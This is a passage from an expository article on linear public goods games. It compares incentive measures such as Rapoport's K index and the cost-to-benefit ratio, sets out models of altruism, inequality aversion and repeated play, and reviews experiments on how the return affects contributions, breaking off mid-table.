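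Weimann and colleagues attribute a slightly stricter version, the minimum profitable coalition, to the economists Douglas Davis and Charles Holt. It is the smallest percentage of the group that must contribute for contributors to earn more than they would if everyone free rode. At a return of 0.5, two contributors earn 20 each, the same as if no one contributed, so the stricter version requires three players, or 75% of the group. Under either version, contributors may still have reason to stop contributing. At a return of 0.75, two contributors earn 30 each, but either could earn 35 by contributing nothing.

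### Rapoport's K index

Psychologists often use an index that Anatol Rapoport introduced for the two-player prisoner's dilemma in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967). It uses the game's four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The index is

K = (R − P) / (T − S).

It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a strong conflict between self-interest and the common interest. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, give an extension to larger groups by the psychologist Samuel Komorita. R and P become the earnings when everyone cooperates and when nobody does, T becomes the earnings of a lone defector, and S those of a lone cooperator. (Their method section prints the numerator as P − R, which would make every value negative.)

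In the linear public goods game, the numerator is the gap, e(nm − 1). A lone free rider earns e + m(n − 1)e and a lone contributor earns me, so

K = (nm − 1) / (1 + m(n − 2)).

In the example, K is (40 − 20)/(50 − 10) = 0.5. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments, uses the same four payoffs to convert an MPCR into K, so that public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas can be compared on one scale.

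With four players and 20 tokens each, the measures take these values:

| Measure | Formula | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per player | e(nm − 1) | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Temptation | e(1 − m) | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Price of anarchy | nm | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost-to-benefit ratio, q | (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)) | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MPCR distance, d | m − 1/n | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Smallest group whose members do no worse by contributing alone | 1/m, rounded up | 4 | 2 | 2 |
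| K index | (nm − 1)/(1 + m(n − 2)) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The usual objection to K is that it mixes different incentives. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead uses three separate indices proposed by the economist Friederike Mengel. Risk is the loss from cooperating with a defector as a share of P, (P − S)/P. Temptation is the gain from defecting against a cooperator as a share of T, (T − R)/T. Efficiency is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection as a share of R, (R − P)/R. An earlier experiment had raised R alone and found more cooperation, but raising R both increases efficiency and reduces temptation, so the result couldn't show which change mattered. Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that let them change one index while holding the other two constant.

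That design is impossible in a linear public goods game, where the risk index is 1 − m, the efficiency index is 1 − 1/(nm), and the temptation index is (1 − m)/(1 + m(n − 1)). In the four-player example, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. All three depend only on m and n, and any two of them determine m and n, so fixing two indices also fixes the third. An experimenter who wants to vary all three independently has to use a game whose payoffs have more free parameters.

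K also helps interpret the 1994 gains table, because in 77 of the 87 experiments students played for extra credit in an economics course rather than for cents. Isaac and colleagues subtracted the lowest amount a student could have earned over all rounds from what the student did earn, then divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible amounts. They multiplied this fraction by 3 and added the result to the student's final average, on a 100-point scale.

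A player earns the most as a lone free rider and the least as a lone contributor, so the divisor in this rule is the T − S in Rapoport's index. Each member therefore gained 3K points if the whole group cooperated fully in every round instead of free riding. For four players, that is 0.375 points at a return of 0.30 and 2.4 points at 0.75. For 100 players, it is 2.86 and 2.98 points. Raising the return in the largest groups increased the nominal gap from $14.50 to $37.00, but the students received points, and the gap in points grew by only about 4%.

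The conversion also changed the temptation to free ride. At a return of 0.30, free riding in every round while all the others contributed fully would have gained a student 1.31 points in a group of four, but only 0.07 points in a group of 100. In cents, the gain was the same in both groups. So the rule that group size doesn't change the temptation at a fixed return did not hold for the rewards in most of these experiments.

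### Games that the measures rank differently

Two games with the same endowment and number of players can differ only in the return. A higher return improves each of these measures, except that the smallest profitable group may stay the same size. The measures can conflict only when the games have different numbers of players.

Two of the designs in Weimann and colleagues' 2019 article show how far apart they can be. One had groups of 8 with a return of 0.25, and the other had groups of up to 100 with a return of 0.04. Every player received 120 euro cents per round. For a full group of 100, the comparison is:

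| Measure | 8 players, m = 0.25 | 100 players, m = 0.04 | Group with the better incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per player | 120 cents | 360 cents | 100 players |
| Temptation | 90 cents | 115.2 cents | 8 players |
| Price of anarchy | 2 | 4 | 100 players |
| Cost-to-benefit ratio, q | 0.43 | 0.24 | 100 players |
| MPCR distance, d | 0.125 | 0.03 | 8 players |
| Smallest profitable group | 4 | 25 | 8 players |
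| K index | 0.40 | 0.61 | 100 players |

A player who contributes one euro loses 96 cents in the large group and 75 cents in the small one. The other members together gain €3.96 in the large group but only €1.75 in the small one, so measures that count the total benefit favour the large group. The temptation does not include that benefit, and d is the net gain divided among all the members, which is 3 cents each in the large group and 12.5 cents in the small one.

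The ranking of two groups can reverse depending on whether we count the contributors each one needs or express them as a percentage of the group. The large group needs 25 of its 100 members to contribute before cooperation pays for them, and the small group needs 4 of its 8. The small group needs fewer people, but the large group has the easier task if we use percentages, as Davis and Holt do.

Some of the measures can never disagree, because they contain the same information. Write C for the private cost of a token, 1 − m, and B for its benefit to the other players, m(n − 1). Then q is C/B. The numerator of K, nm − 1, equals B − C, and its denominator, 1 + m(n − 2), equals B + C. Dividing both by B gives

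K = (1 − q) / (1 + q).

Any game with a lower q therefore has a higher K, whatever the group sizes. In the four-player example, q is 1/3 and K is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. Because the two measures rank linear games in exactly opposite orders, a study that tested them as rival explanations of cooperation could only compare the shapes of their relationships with cooperation.

The same is true of Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which concerns how much weight players would have to give to the group's total. For a public goods game with multiplier r, it equals (1 − r/n)/(r − 1). Since r/n is m, this is the temptation divided by the gap, or C/(B − C), and it falls whenever q falls. In the four-player game, the selfishness level is 3.5 when the return is 0.3, 0.5 when the return is 0.5, and 0.125 when the return is 0.75. Unlike the price of anarchy, it does not change when everyone receives the same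 participation fee.

These measures rank games with equal endowments in four different ways. The gap and the price of anarchy depend only on the multiplier, while the temptation and the smallest profitable group, counted in people, depend only on the return. The ratio q, the K index and the selfishness level all compare the private cost with the benefit to others, and d measures the average member's net gain from one token. Selfish players would keep their tokens in both of Weimann and colleagues' games, so only experiments can show which ranking, if any, matches how much people contribute.

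## How concern for others and repeated play can make full contribution an equilibrium

Selfish players in the dilemma range contribute nothing if they play once or know which round is the last. Full contribution can be an equilibrium if players care about others or if every round has the same chance of being followed by another. The cost-to-benefit ratio q is both the minimum concern needed in the simplest model of altruism and the minimum chance of another round that selfish players need.

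### Weighing other players' earnings

Suppose a player values their own earnings plus a fraction *a* of every other player's earnings. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) use this model in *Private costs and public benefits* and interpret *a* as the most the player would pay, in dollars, to raise others' earnings by one dollar.

A player who contributes one token loses 1 − m, and each of the n − 1 others gains m. Contributing is worthwhile when

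a × m(n − 1) ≥ 1 − m, or a ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)) = q.

For full contribution to be an equilibrium with four players, each must value another player's token at least 0.78 times as much as their own when the return is 0.3, a third as much when it is 0.5, and a ninth as much when it is 0.75.

If a is above q, contributing everything is strictly dominant, so an altruist of this kind does not need to expect the others to contribute. If all four players have a above q, full contribution is the only equilibrium. If two are above q and two below, the first two contribute everything and the others nothing.

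At a fixed return, the threshold falls as the group grows, because each token helps more people. At a return of 0.3, it drops from 0.78 with four players to 0.024 with 100. Someone who would give up three cents to give others a dollar should therefore contribute everything in the larger group. If the multiplier stays at 1.2 instead, the threshold rises slightly, from 0.78 with four players to 0.83 with 40.

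The tiny threshold for the large group may be too low, because the model counts only the total benefit to others, however thinly it is spread. In two of Goeree and colleagues' games, a token was worth 5 cents to its owner if kept and 2 cents if contributed. Contributing it also gave 6 cents to one other person in the first game and 2 cents to each of three others in the second. The threshold is 0.5 in both games, but people gave an average of 7.7 of their 25 tokens in the first and 4.9 in the second. If people discount benefits spread over many recipients, cooperation in large groups takes more altruism than q indicates.

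### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, (1 − m)/(nm − 1), is a weight on the group's total earnings, including the player's own. In the four-player game with a return of 0.5, it is 0.5, while a, the weight on the other players' earnings alone, only has to be 0.33. The two numbers describe the same preferences, because a player who adds half the group's total to their own earnings counts their own tokens 1.5 times and everyone else's 0.5 times, and 0.5/1.5 is 0.33. In general, a selfishness level s corresponds to a = s/(1 + s).

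Apt and Schäfer prove that several other ways of modelling altruism are equivalent in this sense. One of them divides a player's concern between their own earnings and the group's average earnings. The weight on the average must then be at least n(1 − m)/(n − 1). For four players, the thresholds are:

| Where the weight goes | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each other player's earnings, added to one's own (a) | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
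| The group's total, added to one's own (selfishness level) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The group's average, with the rest on one's own | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same threshold can seem to require almost no altruism or a lot, depending on the scale. For 100 players at a return of 0.3, a weight of 0.024 on each of the other players is equivalent to a weight of 0.71 on the group average.

The last row of the table can also be explained without altruism. Suppose selfish players agree in advance to pool two-thirds of whatever they earn and divide it equally. At a return of 0.5, a lone free rider earns 50 tokens before sharing and the other three earn 30 each. The free rider keeps a third of the 50, about 16.7, and receives a quarter of the pooled 93.3, about 23.3, for a total of 40. Each player earns the same amount when everyone contributes fully. If they share more than two-thirds, a selfish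 player prefers to contribute. Apt and Schäfer describe the same transformation as a game designer redistributing a fixed budget.

They also find that the selfishness level falls as the group grows in their prisoner's dilemma for many players, but rises in their public goods game. The results differ because they hold the benefit to every other player fixed in the first game and the multiplier fixed in the second. That benefit is m, and if m is fixed in both games, the two formulas are identical.

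In some other games, such as Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, no weight on the total payoff is large enough to make the social optimum an equilibrium. Players in that game take shares of a resource that loses value as total use grows. When a player takes slightly more than at the social optimum, the loss to the group is vanishingly small compared with the player's gain. A linear public goods game has a finite threshold because each withdrawn token reduces the group's total payoff by the same amount, nm − 1.

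### Pleasure in giving

People may also enjoy giving for its own sake, regardless of how much it helps anyone. Economists call this warm glow. If each contributed token gives a player pleasure worth g tokens, contributing is worthwhile when

g ≥ 1 − m.

The threshold is 0.7 at a return of 0.3, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.25 at 0.75. It is the same for groups of any size because only the private cost matters. Expanding a group from four people to 100 at a fixed return should therefore change nothing for a player moved by warm glow, but it should make an altruist much more willing to contribute.

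In an ordinary public goods game, raising the return makes giving both cheaper for the contributor and more helpful to others, so it cannot separate concern for others from warm glow. Goeree and colleagues set separate returns for the contributor and the other players. People generally gave more when the others gained more at the same private cost, which warm glow alone cannot explain.

### Disliking unequal earnings

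Neither altruists nor people who enjoy giving care, in these models, whether the others contribute too. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose a preference that does depend on this. Their players dislike earning less than others, and also dislike earning more, though no more strongly. For player i with earnings xᵢ,

utility = xᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead).

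Both averages include all n − 1 other players. The average for players who are ahead counts everyone else as zero, and so does the average for players who are behind. The model assumes that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α.

Everyone receives the same income from the pool, so two players' earnings differ only by what they contributed. Suppose all the others contribute the same amount and player i gives one token less. This saves i 1 − m but puts i one token ahead of everyone else, which lowers i's utility by β. Player i therefore matches the others if β is at least 1 − m. Player i never gains by giving one token more than the others, because it costs 1 − m and also puts i behind.

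A player whose β is below 1 − m never contributes, because contributing a token loses the player 1 − m and reduces their discomfort at being ahead by at most β. The thresholds are the same as for warm glow, but a high β only makes a player willing to match others. If they expect nobody else to contribute, they will keep everything.

Such a player also gives up on cooperation if too many others free ride. Suppose a share f of the other players contribute nothing and the rest contribute a common amount. By giving one token less, a contributor saves 1 − m, reduces the discomfort of being behind the free riders by αf, and moves ahead of the other contributors at a cost of β(1 − f). Contributing remains the best choice if

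1 − f ≥ (1 − m + α) / (α + β).

With α = 1, β = 0.6 and a return of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.94, so in a group of four all three others have to contribute. At a return of 0.75, the right-hand side falls to 0.78, but all three still have to contribute, because two out of three is only 0.67.

Fehr and Schmidt also give a condition that needs no information about α. If k players have a β below 1 − m, nobody contributes in equilibrium whenever

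k / (n − 1) > m / 2.

In a group of four with a return of 0.5, a single such player is enough, because 1/3 is greater than 1/4. Even contributors with α and β both at 0.9 would stop contributing. By keeping one token, each would gain 0.5 in payoff and 0.3 from narrowing the gap to the free rider, but lose only 0.6 from moving ahead of the other two contributors.

Fehr and Schmidt say that one such player is enough in all the experiments they review except those with groups of ten. They overlook the groups of four with a return of 0.75, where 1/3 is less than 0.375. This does not affect their prediction, because contributors in those groups would tolerate one free rider only if their β were above 0.75, and the highest value Fehr and Schmidt assume is 0.6.

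They take their values of β from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. They assume that β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. At a return of 0.5, only people with a β of 0.6 would ever contribute. The chance that four randomly chosen people all have that β is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, so almost every group of four should contribute nothing.

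In the last rounds of the reviewed experiments, which involved 1,042 people, 73% contributed nothing. This is weak evidence for inequality aversion, because a model of purely selfish players also predicts zero contributions, and neither model explains the other 27%.

Games with punishment distinguish the two models better. When players can pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions, selfish players never do so, and the selfish model still predicts zero contributions. A player who strongly dislikes earning less than others will pay to reduce a free rider's earnings. The same α that makes people abandon cooperation in the ordinary game can therefore sustain it here. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61.1% of groups of four could sustain full contribution, and in the experiment they wanted to explain, about 80% of people contributed everything in the last round. However,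 their calculation assumes that players with a β of 0.6 are willing to match others' contributions, when the experiment's return of 0.4 makes those players exactly indifferent about doing so.

Inequality aversion does not always favour the social optimum. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012), in *Heterogeneous Reactions to Heterogeneity in Returns from Public Goods*, studied groups of four in which two players had a return of 0.5 and two had 0.3. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, any equilibrium with contributions must give all four the same earnings, which requires the high-return players to give 7/3 as much as the others. With 20 tokens each, the high-return players can give at most 20 each and the low-return players about 8.6 each. Everyone then earns about 28.6, for a total of 114. Full contribution would raise the total to 128, but the high-return players would earn 40 each and the low-return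 players 24 each.

### Conditional cooperation and beliefs

A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more. An inequality-averse player with a high enough β is an extreme case who matches the others token for token. To measure such preferences, Fischbacher and colleagues used a method from 2001. Each person chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A die roll selected one person in each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. The table shows how someone wants to respond to a given average contribution, whatever they expect the others to do.

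If all players are perfect matchers, any common contribution is an equilibrium. With 20 tokens each, they could all give 0, 7 or 20, and no player would want to change their contribution alone, even though they would all prefer everyone to give 20. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect each other to give, which made no difference to selfish players.

Wolff (2025), in *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"*, gives an example with pairs of players who can each contribute 0, 1 or 2. Half the population are perfect matchers, who give exactly what the other player gives. A quarter are free riders, who always give 0, and the last quarter are limited matchers, who match the other player only up to 1. Two perfect matchers have three equilibria, in which both give 0, both give 1 or both give 2. A perfect matcher and a limited matcher have only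 the first two. If either player is a free rider, the only equilibrium is for both to give 0.

If every pair reaches its best equilibrium, 43.75% of choices are 0, 31.25% are 1 and 25% are 2, so contributions total 41% of the maximum. If everyone expects the worst, all choices are 0. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so a low contribution does not show that someone is selfish.

Uncertainty about what others will give can reduce contributions almost as much as pessimism. If a player thinks that the others will either all contribute everything or all contribute nothing, the earlier Fehr–Schmidt condition on the share of contributors also applies to the probability that they contribute everything. A player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 must put that probability at 94% or more when the return is 0.5, and at 78% or more when it is 0.75. Many people who are willing to match full contribution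 may therefore give nothing.

Fischbacher and colleagues' results fit the idea that expectations themselves affect contributions. Unequal returns lowered people's ordinary contributions but not, on average, their conditional contributions, which are the amounts they would give in response to specified contributions by others. The researchers concluded that people had mainly become more pessimistic about what others would contribute.

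Real groups often seem to have more than one equilibrium. In *What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?* (2017), Wolff asked experienced participants how they would respond to every combination of contributions by the others, and worked out the equilibria for every group they could have formed. For three players with a return of 0.5, 37.7% of the groups had more than one equilibrium. The Fehr–Schmidt model with its original values predicts 6.4%, the chance that all three players have a β of 0.6. In 21.4% of groups, one equilibrium had nobody contributing and another had average contributions of at least 80%. In another 60.1%, the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute.

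The model looks more accurate for pairs with a return of 0.75. It predicts several equilibria in 49% of cases, and Wolff found them in 57%. But the prediction assumes that people with a β of exactly 0.25, who are indifferent at that return, are willing to match. If they were counted as unwilling, it would be 16%.

The 2025 paper tests whether equilibria built from measured preferences predict what other people do in a single round. These equilibria predicted choices better than rival models of social preferences did, especially for pairs, although most participants knew nothing about their partners' preferences. When several equilibria existed, people most often chose the one that was best for everyone, but many did not. Wolff suggests that agreeing beforehand on how to select an equilibrium could solve many public goods problems. That would help only groups that have a cooperative equilibrium,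 and most of the three-player groups had none.

### Selfish players with no known last round

Suppose instead that players care only about their own tokens, and that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Under a grim trigger strategy, each player contributes everything until someone contributes less, then contributes nothing in every later round.

A player who defects gains the temptation, e(1 − m), once. In every later round the player then loses the gap, e(nm − 1). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

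δ/(1 − δ) × (nm − 1) ≥ 1 − m.

Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)) = q.

For four players at a return of 0.5, the game must continue with a probability of at least 0.33. The first inequality also shows that the selfishness level equals the minimum expected number of further rounds needed to sustain full contribution. For four players, this is 3.5 rounds at a return of 0.3, 0.5 rounds at a return of 0.5 and 0.125 rounds at a return of 0.75.

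The altruism threshold is the same number because the game is symmetric. One player's token gives the other n − 1 players a total of m(n − 1), and one token from each of them gives that player the same amount. An altruist gives up 1 − m to provide this benefit to the others, and weights it by a. A selfish player in the repeated game gives up 1 − m in this round to keep the others contributing in the next, and so receives the same benefit if the next round occurs, which has probability δ.

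The two thresholds differ when returns are unequal. In the groups with returns of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, a low-return player's token gives the others 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the altruism threshold is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. One token from each of the others gives that player 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the continuation probability must be at least 0.7/0.9, or 0.78.

Altruism and repetition can also reinforce each other. With four players and a return of 0.5, a weight of 0.1 on each other player's earnings is far too low to produce contributions in a single round. But it reduces the gain from defecting from 10 tokens to 7 and raises the loss in each later round from 20 to 26. This lowers the continuation probability needed for full contribution from 0.33 to 0.21.

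### Limits of the threat

Repetition makes full contribution possible but not certain. If everyone expects the others to free ride in every round, nobody gains by contributing, so universal free riding remains an equilibrium for any δ. When δ is at least q, any common contribution between zero and the full endowment is also an equilibrium, because lowering the common contribution shrinks the immediate gain from free riding and the later loss in the same proportion. Selfish players in this repeated game therefore all have to expect the same outcome, much as conditional cooperators do in a single round.

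Part of a group can also cooperate without the rest. At a return of 0.5, three of four players can keep contributing everything even if the fourth never contributes. Each of the three earns 30 per round, while a defector among them would get 40 once and 20 per round afterwards. They therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, compared with 0.33 when all four contribute.

If δ is below q, no threat can sustain full contribution. The grim trigger already reduces each player's payoff to their endowment, and players can always guarantee themselves that much by contributing nothing.

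The threat also depends on players noticing a defection. In the standard experiment they see the group's total after each round, so they can tell that someone contributed less than the full amount, but not who. Since the pool pays everyone equally, they cannot withhold its returns from the defector alone. They can only stop contributing, which also hurts the players who contributed in full.

If the other players notice a defection one round late, the defector benefits from their contributions for two rounds instead of one. The condition becomes δ² ≥ q, which raises the required probability from 0.33 to 0.58 at a return of 0.5, and from 0.78 to 0.88 at a return of 0.3.

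The formula is least believable for large groups. For 100 players at a return of 0.3, q is 0.024, so a 3% chance of another round should be enough to sustain full contribution. The threshold is this low because the formula assumes that if one person stops contributing, the other 99 will stop for good. If they would keep contributing despite a single free rider, as real groups of that size might, a selfish player has no reason to contribute.

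### Finite and indefinite games in the laboratory

Backward induction rules out contributions when the last round is known and everyone is selfish and knows that the others are too. Ambrus and Pathak explain cooperation in such games as the result of a mix of selfish players and reciprocal ones, who respond to what others gave earlier. Selfish players contribute in early rounds to encourage the reciprocal players to give, and stop near the end.

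At a return of 0.5, for example, a selfish player in a group of four loses 0.5 on a token contributed now. Contributing is worthwhile if the other three respond by adding more than one token in total in the next round, or more than a third of a token each, which is the same value as q. In the last round, no one can respond later, so selfish players keep everything.

Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, compared games with a fixed number of rounds with games that ended at random. Participants played a series of games. Contributions rose with the return, as expected if q matters. But warm glow and inequality aversion also predict this, so the result does not show that the prospect of future rounds was responsible.

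If people contributed mainly because of the prospect of future rounds, they should give more overall in games with no known end than in games with a known one. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no consistent evidence that they did. Theory allows this result, because free riding is also an equilibrium of the indefinite game, but it gives little support to the idea that the grim trigger accounts for most laboratory cooperation.

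As people gained experience over the series, their final-round contributions fell sharply in games with a known end compared with games that ended by chance. This fits Ambrus and Pathak's account, in which selfish players contribute while the others can still respond, and learn over several games when to stop.

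## What people do when the return changes and the group size stays fixed

A selfish player who decides only once contributes nothing at any return inside the dilemma range. So if contributions rise with the return, some people must be doing something other than maximising their own tokens from a single round.

A rise in contributions with the return would not show why people contribute. A higher return lowers the threshold at which altruists, people who enjoy giving, people who dislike being ahead of others, and selfish players with no known last round will contribute. If contributions in a single round did not change with the return, that would count against the first three explanations.

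### The early experiments

In 1984, Isaac, Walker and Thomas ran their groups of 4 and 10 for ten rounds at returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Average contributions over all ten rounds, as a share of the endowment, were:

| Group size | m = 0.30 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 57% |
| 10 | 33% | 59% |

In groups of four, the higher return tripled contributions. Much of the difference developed as the game went on. Across both group sizes, players gave 43% in the first round at the lower return and 60% at the higher one, a difference of 17 percentage points. By the tenth round they gave 17% and 57%, a difference of 40 points.

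One set of first-round results showed no effect of the return. Players in groups of ten who had taken part in an earlier session gave 46% in the first round at a return of 0.30 and 44% at 0.75. The sample was small and single rounds are noisy, but this was an early hint that the return may affect first decisions less than later ones.

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled these results with later ones in a meta-analysis. Zelmer screened 349 studies, kept 27 covering 711 groups, and found that contributions rose significantly with the return. Contributions were also higher when groups stayed together for the whole session, and lower when experimenters asked people beforehand what they expected others to do. Because the 27 studies differed in many ways besides the return, the meta-analysis is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its shape.

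In *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007) ran groups of four at returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) lists the study as one of fourteen replications of the 1984 finding. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues treat a person's first contribution as a measure of how cooperative that person is. This works only at a fixed return. If people contribute more at first when the return is higher, someone who gives half their tokens at 0.3 is probably more cooperative than someone who gives half at 0.75.

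### Twelve returns in groups of three

An experiment that tests only two returns cannot show how contributions change between them. Van den Berg and colleagues tested twelve, with 54 people at each return. They recruited the 648 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person played ten rounds at a single return, with new partners each round. In each round, players had 5 points and 20 seconds to decide how many to contribute (35 seconds in the first two rounds), and then saw what each partner had given.

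The stakes were small, since a point was worth two cents. As the return rose from its lowest to its highest level, the gap between full cooperation and free riding grew from 1 cent to 15 cents per player per round, while the temptation to free ride fell from 6.3 cents to 1.7.

As the return increased, contributions rose steeply and then flattened near 63% of the endowment. According to the fitted curve, each increase of 0.02 in the return raises the average contribution by 4 to 12% when the return is between 0.35 and 0.55, by 1 to 4% between 0.55 and 0.7, and by less than 1% above that. About 80% of the total increase occurs below a return of 0.58, and 90% below 0.64. In the first round alone, the response is weaker but has nearly the same shape, with 80% of the increase below 0.57.

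A researcher who compared returns of 0.7 and 0.8 in this setting would therefore find almost no difference in contributions, and might wrongly conclude that people ignore the return. Van den Berg and colleagues warn that the flattening may start at a higher return in a laboratory, where people tend to contribute less than online.

None of the usual measures of the incentive levels off as early as contributions do. At a return of 0.58, contributions have completed 80% of their total change between the lowest and highest returns in the experiment. The cost-to-benefit ratio q has completed 66% of its change and the K index 53%. The gap and the temptation have completed only 46%, because both change at a constant rate as the return rises.

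The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequality aversion, with its original parameter values, predicts the change in contributions at the wrong returns. People with a β of 0.25 become willing to match others only when the return passes 0.75. The predicted share of groups of three in which everyone is willing to match therefore jumps from 6.4% at a return of 0.733 to 34.3% at 0.833, but actual contributions barely changed between those two returns.

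Average contributions can exceed the 63% plateau under other conditions. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Returns ranged from 0.06 to 0.7, yet people gave 73% of their endowments on average even in games without punishment. Games lasted up to 30 rounds, and in some of them players could chat or reward one another, which van den Berg's players could not do.

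Alsobay and colleagues designed the experiment to find out when punishment helps groups. The return is not among the six features they name as the best predictors of that, but its absence is little evidence of how the return affects contributions, because a feature that raises contributions equally with and without punishment would not help predict what punishment adds.

In van den Berg's experiment, as in 1984, the effect of the return grew with repetition. Average contributions fell from 38% to 17% at the lowest return, but only from 68% to 61% at the highest, so the difference widened from 30 points to 44. Players had new partners each round, so they could not have been punishing a particular free rider. Instead, conditional cooperators who met several people who gave little may have learned to expect little from their next partners, and such meetings were more common from the start at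 a low return.

However, the rounds were not fully separate. Each player had two partners in each round, or 20 over ten rounds, but a session had only 17 other people. Anyone who played all ten rounds must therefore have been grouped with someone more than once. The first round avoids this problem, although players had already been through two practice rounds and knew that more rounds would follow.

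### A single decision

In the main study by Struwe and colleagues, 952 people in groups of four each made only one contribution and never interacted with their group again. Some were members of the British public, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The others were Austrian students, who took part either online or in a laboratory. Everyone had to answer questions about the game correctly before continuing, including what the return was.

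Each person faced one of three treatments. The first combined a return of 0.4 with an endowment of 100 units, and the second doubled the return to 0.8. The third also had a return of 0.8 but halved the endowment to 50. In units per player, the incentives were:

| | m = 0.4, endowment 100 | m = 0.8, endowment 100 | m = 0.8, endowment 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings if nobody contributes | 100 | 100 | 50 |
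| Earnings if everyone contributes everything | 160 | 320 | 160 |
| Gap | 60 | 220 | 110 |
| Temptation | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost-to-benefit ratio, q | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Halving the endowment when the return doubles keeps the payoff from full cooperation the same. If the endowment stayed fixed, that payoff would double too, and people might respond to the larger sum. Isaac, Walker and Thomas had also reduced the endowment at their higher return.

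Struwe and colleagues describe this treatment as keeping the "maximum gains from full cooperation" constant. Final earnings under full cooperation do stay at 160 units. But players start with only 50 units, which is all they have if nobody contributes, so full cooperation gains them 110 units instead of 60. Doubling the return while keeping the gap at 60 would have required an endowment of about 27 units.

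Average contributions were between 40% and 50% of the endowment in every treatment. With the endowment unchanged, contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower when the return was doubled (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). With the halved endowment, they were 4.7 points higher than at the low return (−0.9 to 10.3). Neither difference was statistically significant, either overall or within any of the three groups of participants.

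Struwe and colleagues say their pooled sample lets them exclude effects as small as 8 points, but that is the smallest effect they would have had an 80% chance of detecting. The confidence intervals are a better guide to which effects remain plausible. They make an 8-point rise implausible when the endowment stays the same, but do not rule one out when it is halved.

Struwe and colleagues ran this simpler study because the results of an earlier, more complicated one had surprised them. The earlier study put 1,280 people in groups of eight, in which four "providers" could contribute to the pool and four "beneficiaries" only received income from it. Doubling the return changed the providers' contributions by +1.6 points when beneficiaries were passive and by −2.8 points when they could donate money to the providers. These estimates are less precise, with intervals reaching 10.5 and 6.4 points.

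Confusion does not seem to be the reason, since only 2.8% of participants in the simpler study said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. People who said they wanted to increase everyone's earnings gave about 24 points more than others, and those who said they mistrusted the group gave 15 points less. Contributions also varied widely within each treatment, so most people were not following a rule that ignores the return, such as always giving nothing, half or everything.

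The result fits poorly with the simplest models of unselfish players. When q falls from 0.5 to 0.083, every altruist who values another player's token at between 0.083 and 0.5 of their own should switch from giving nothing to giving everything. If contributions rose by 5 points, the most that the interval allows with an unchanged endowment, only about one person in twenty would be such an altruist. The same applies to people who get pleasure worth between 0.2 and 0.6 tokens from giving a token. Both types should give more even if they expect no more from others.

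### Do expectations carry the effect?

Struwe and colleagues explain their result mainly by what people expected of one another. Before contributing, most participants estimated the average contribution of the rest of their group, and they earned more for an accurate estimate. Doubling the return lowered these estimates by 1.2 points with the full endowment and raised them by 1.6 points with the halved one. People who expected more from others gave more, by 0.63 to 1.03 units for each extra unit expected, and this relationship was about equally strong at both returns.

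If most people try to match what others give, and nobody expects others to give more, contributions will not change. But this does not explain why doubling the return did not raise people's expectations. They estimated that others would give 39% to 49% of the endowment, which was close to what others actually gave, so they may have correctly predicted that others would not respond to the return.

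Asking for estimates might itself have affected the contributions, as Zelmer's meta-analysis suggests. To check this, Struwe and colleagues had 236 of the 952 people contribute before giving their estimates. The order made no systematic difference.

Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, found that people expect others to contribute more when the return is higher. The 936 participants, aged 18 to 25 and recruited through Prolific, had 10 tokens each and saw only one return, 0.4 or 0.8, in groups of 3 or 9. They first filled in a table showing how much they would contribute depending on what the others gave. Then they made one ordinary contribution and estimated what the others would give. In a second study, 1,200 people did the same in groups of 3 or 30.

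When the return doubled, estimates and contributions rose by these amounts, in tokens out of 10:

| Study and group size | Returns compared | Rise in expected contribution of others | Rise in own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
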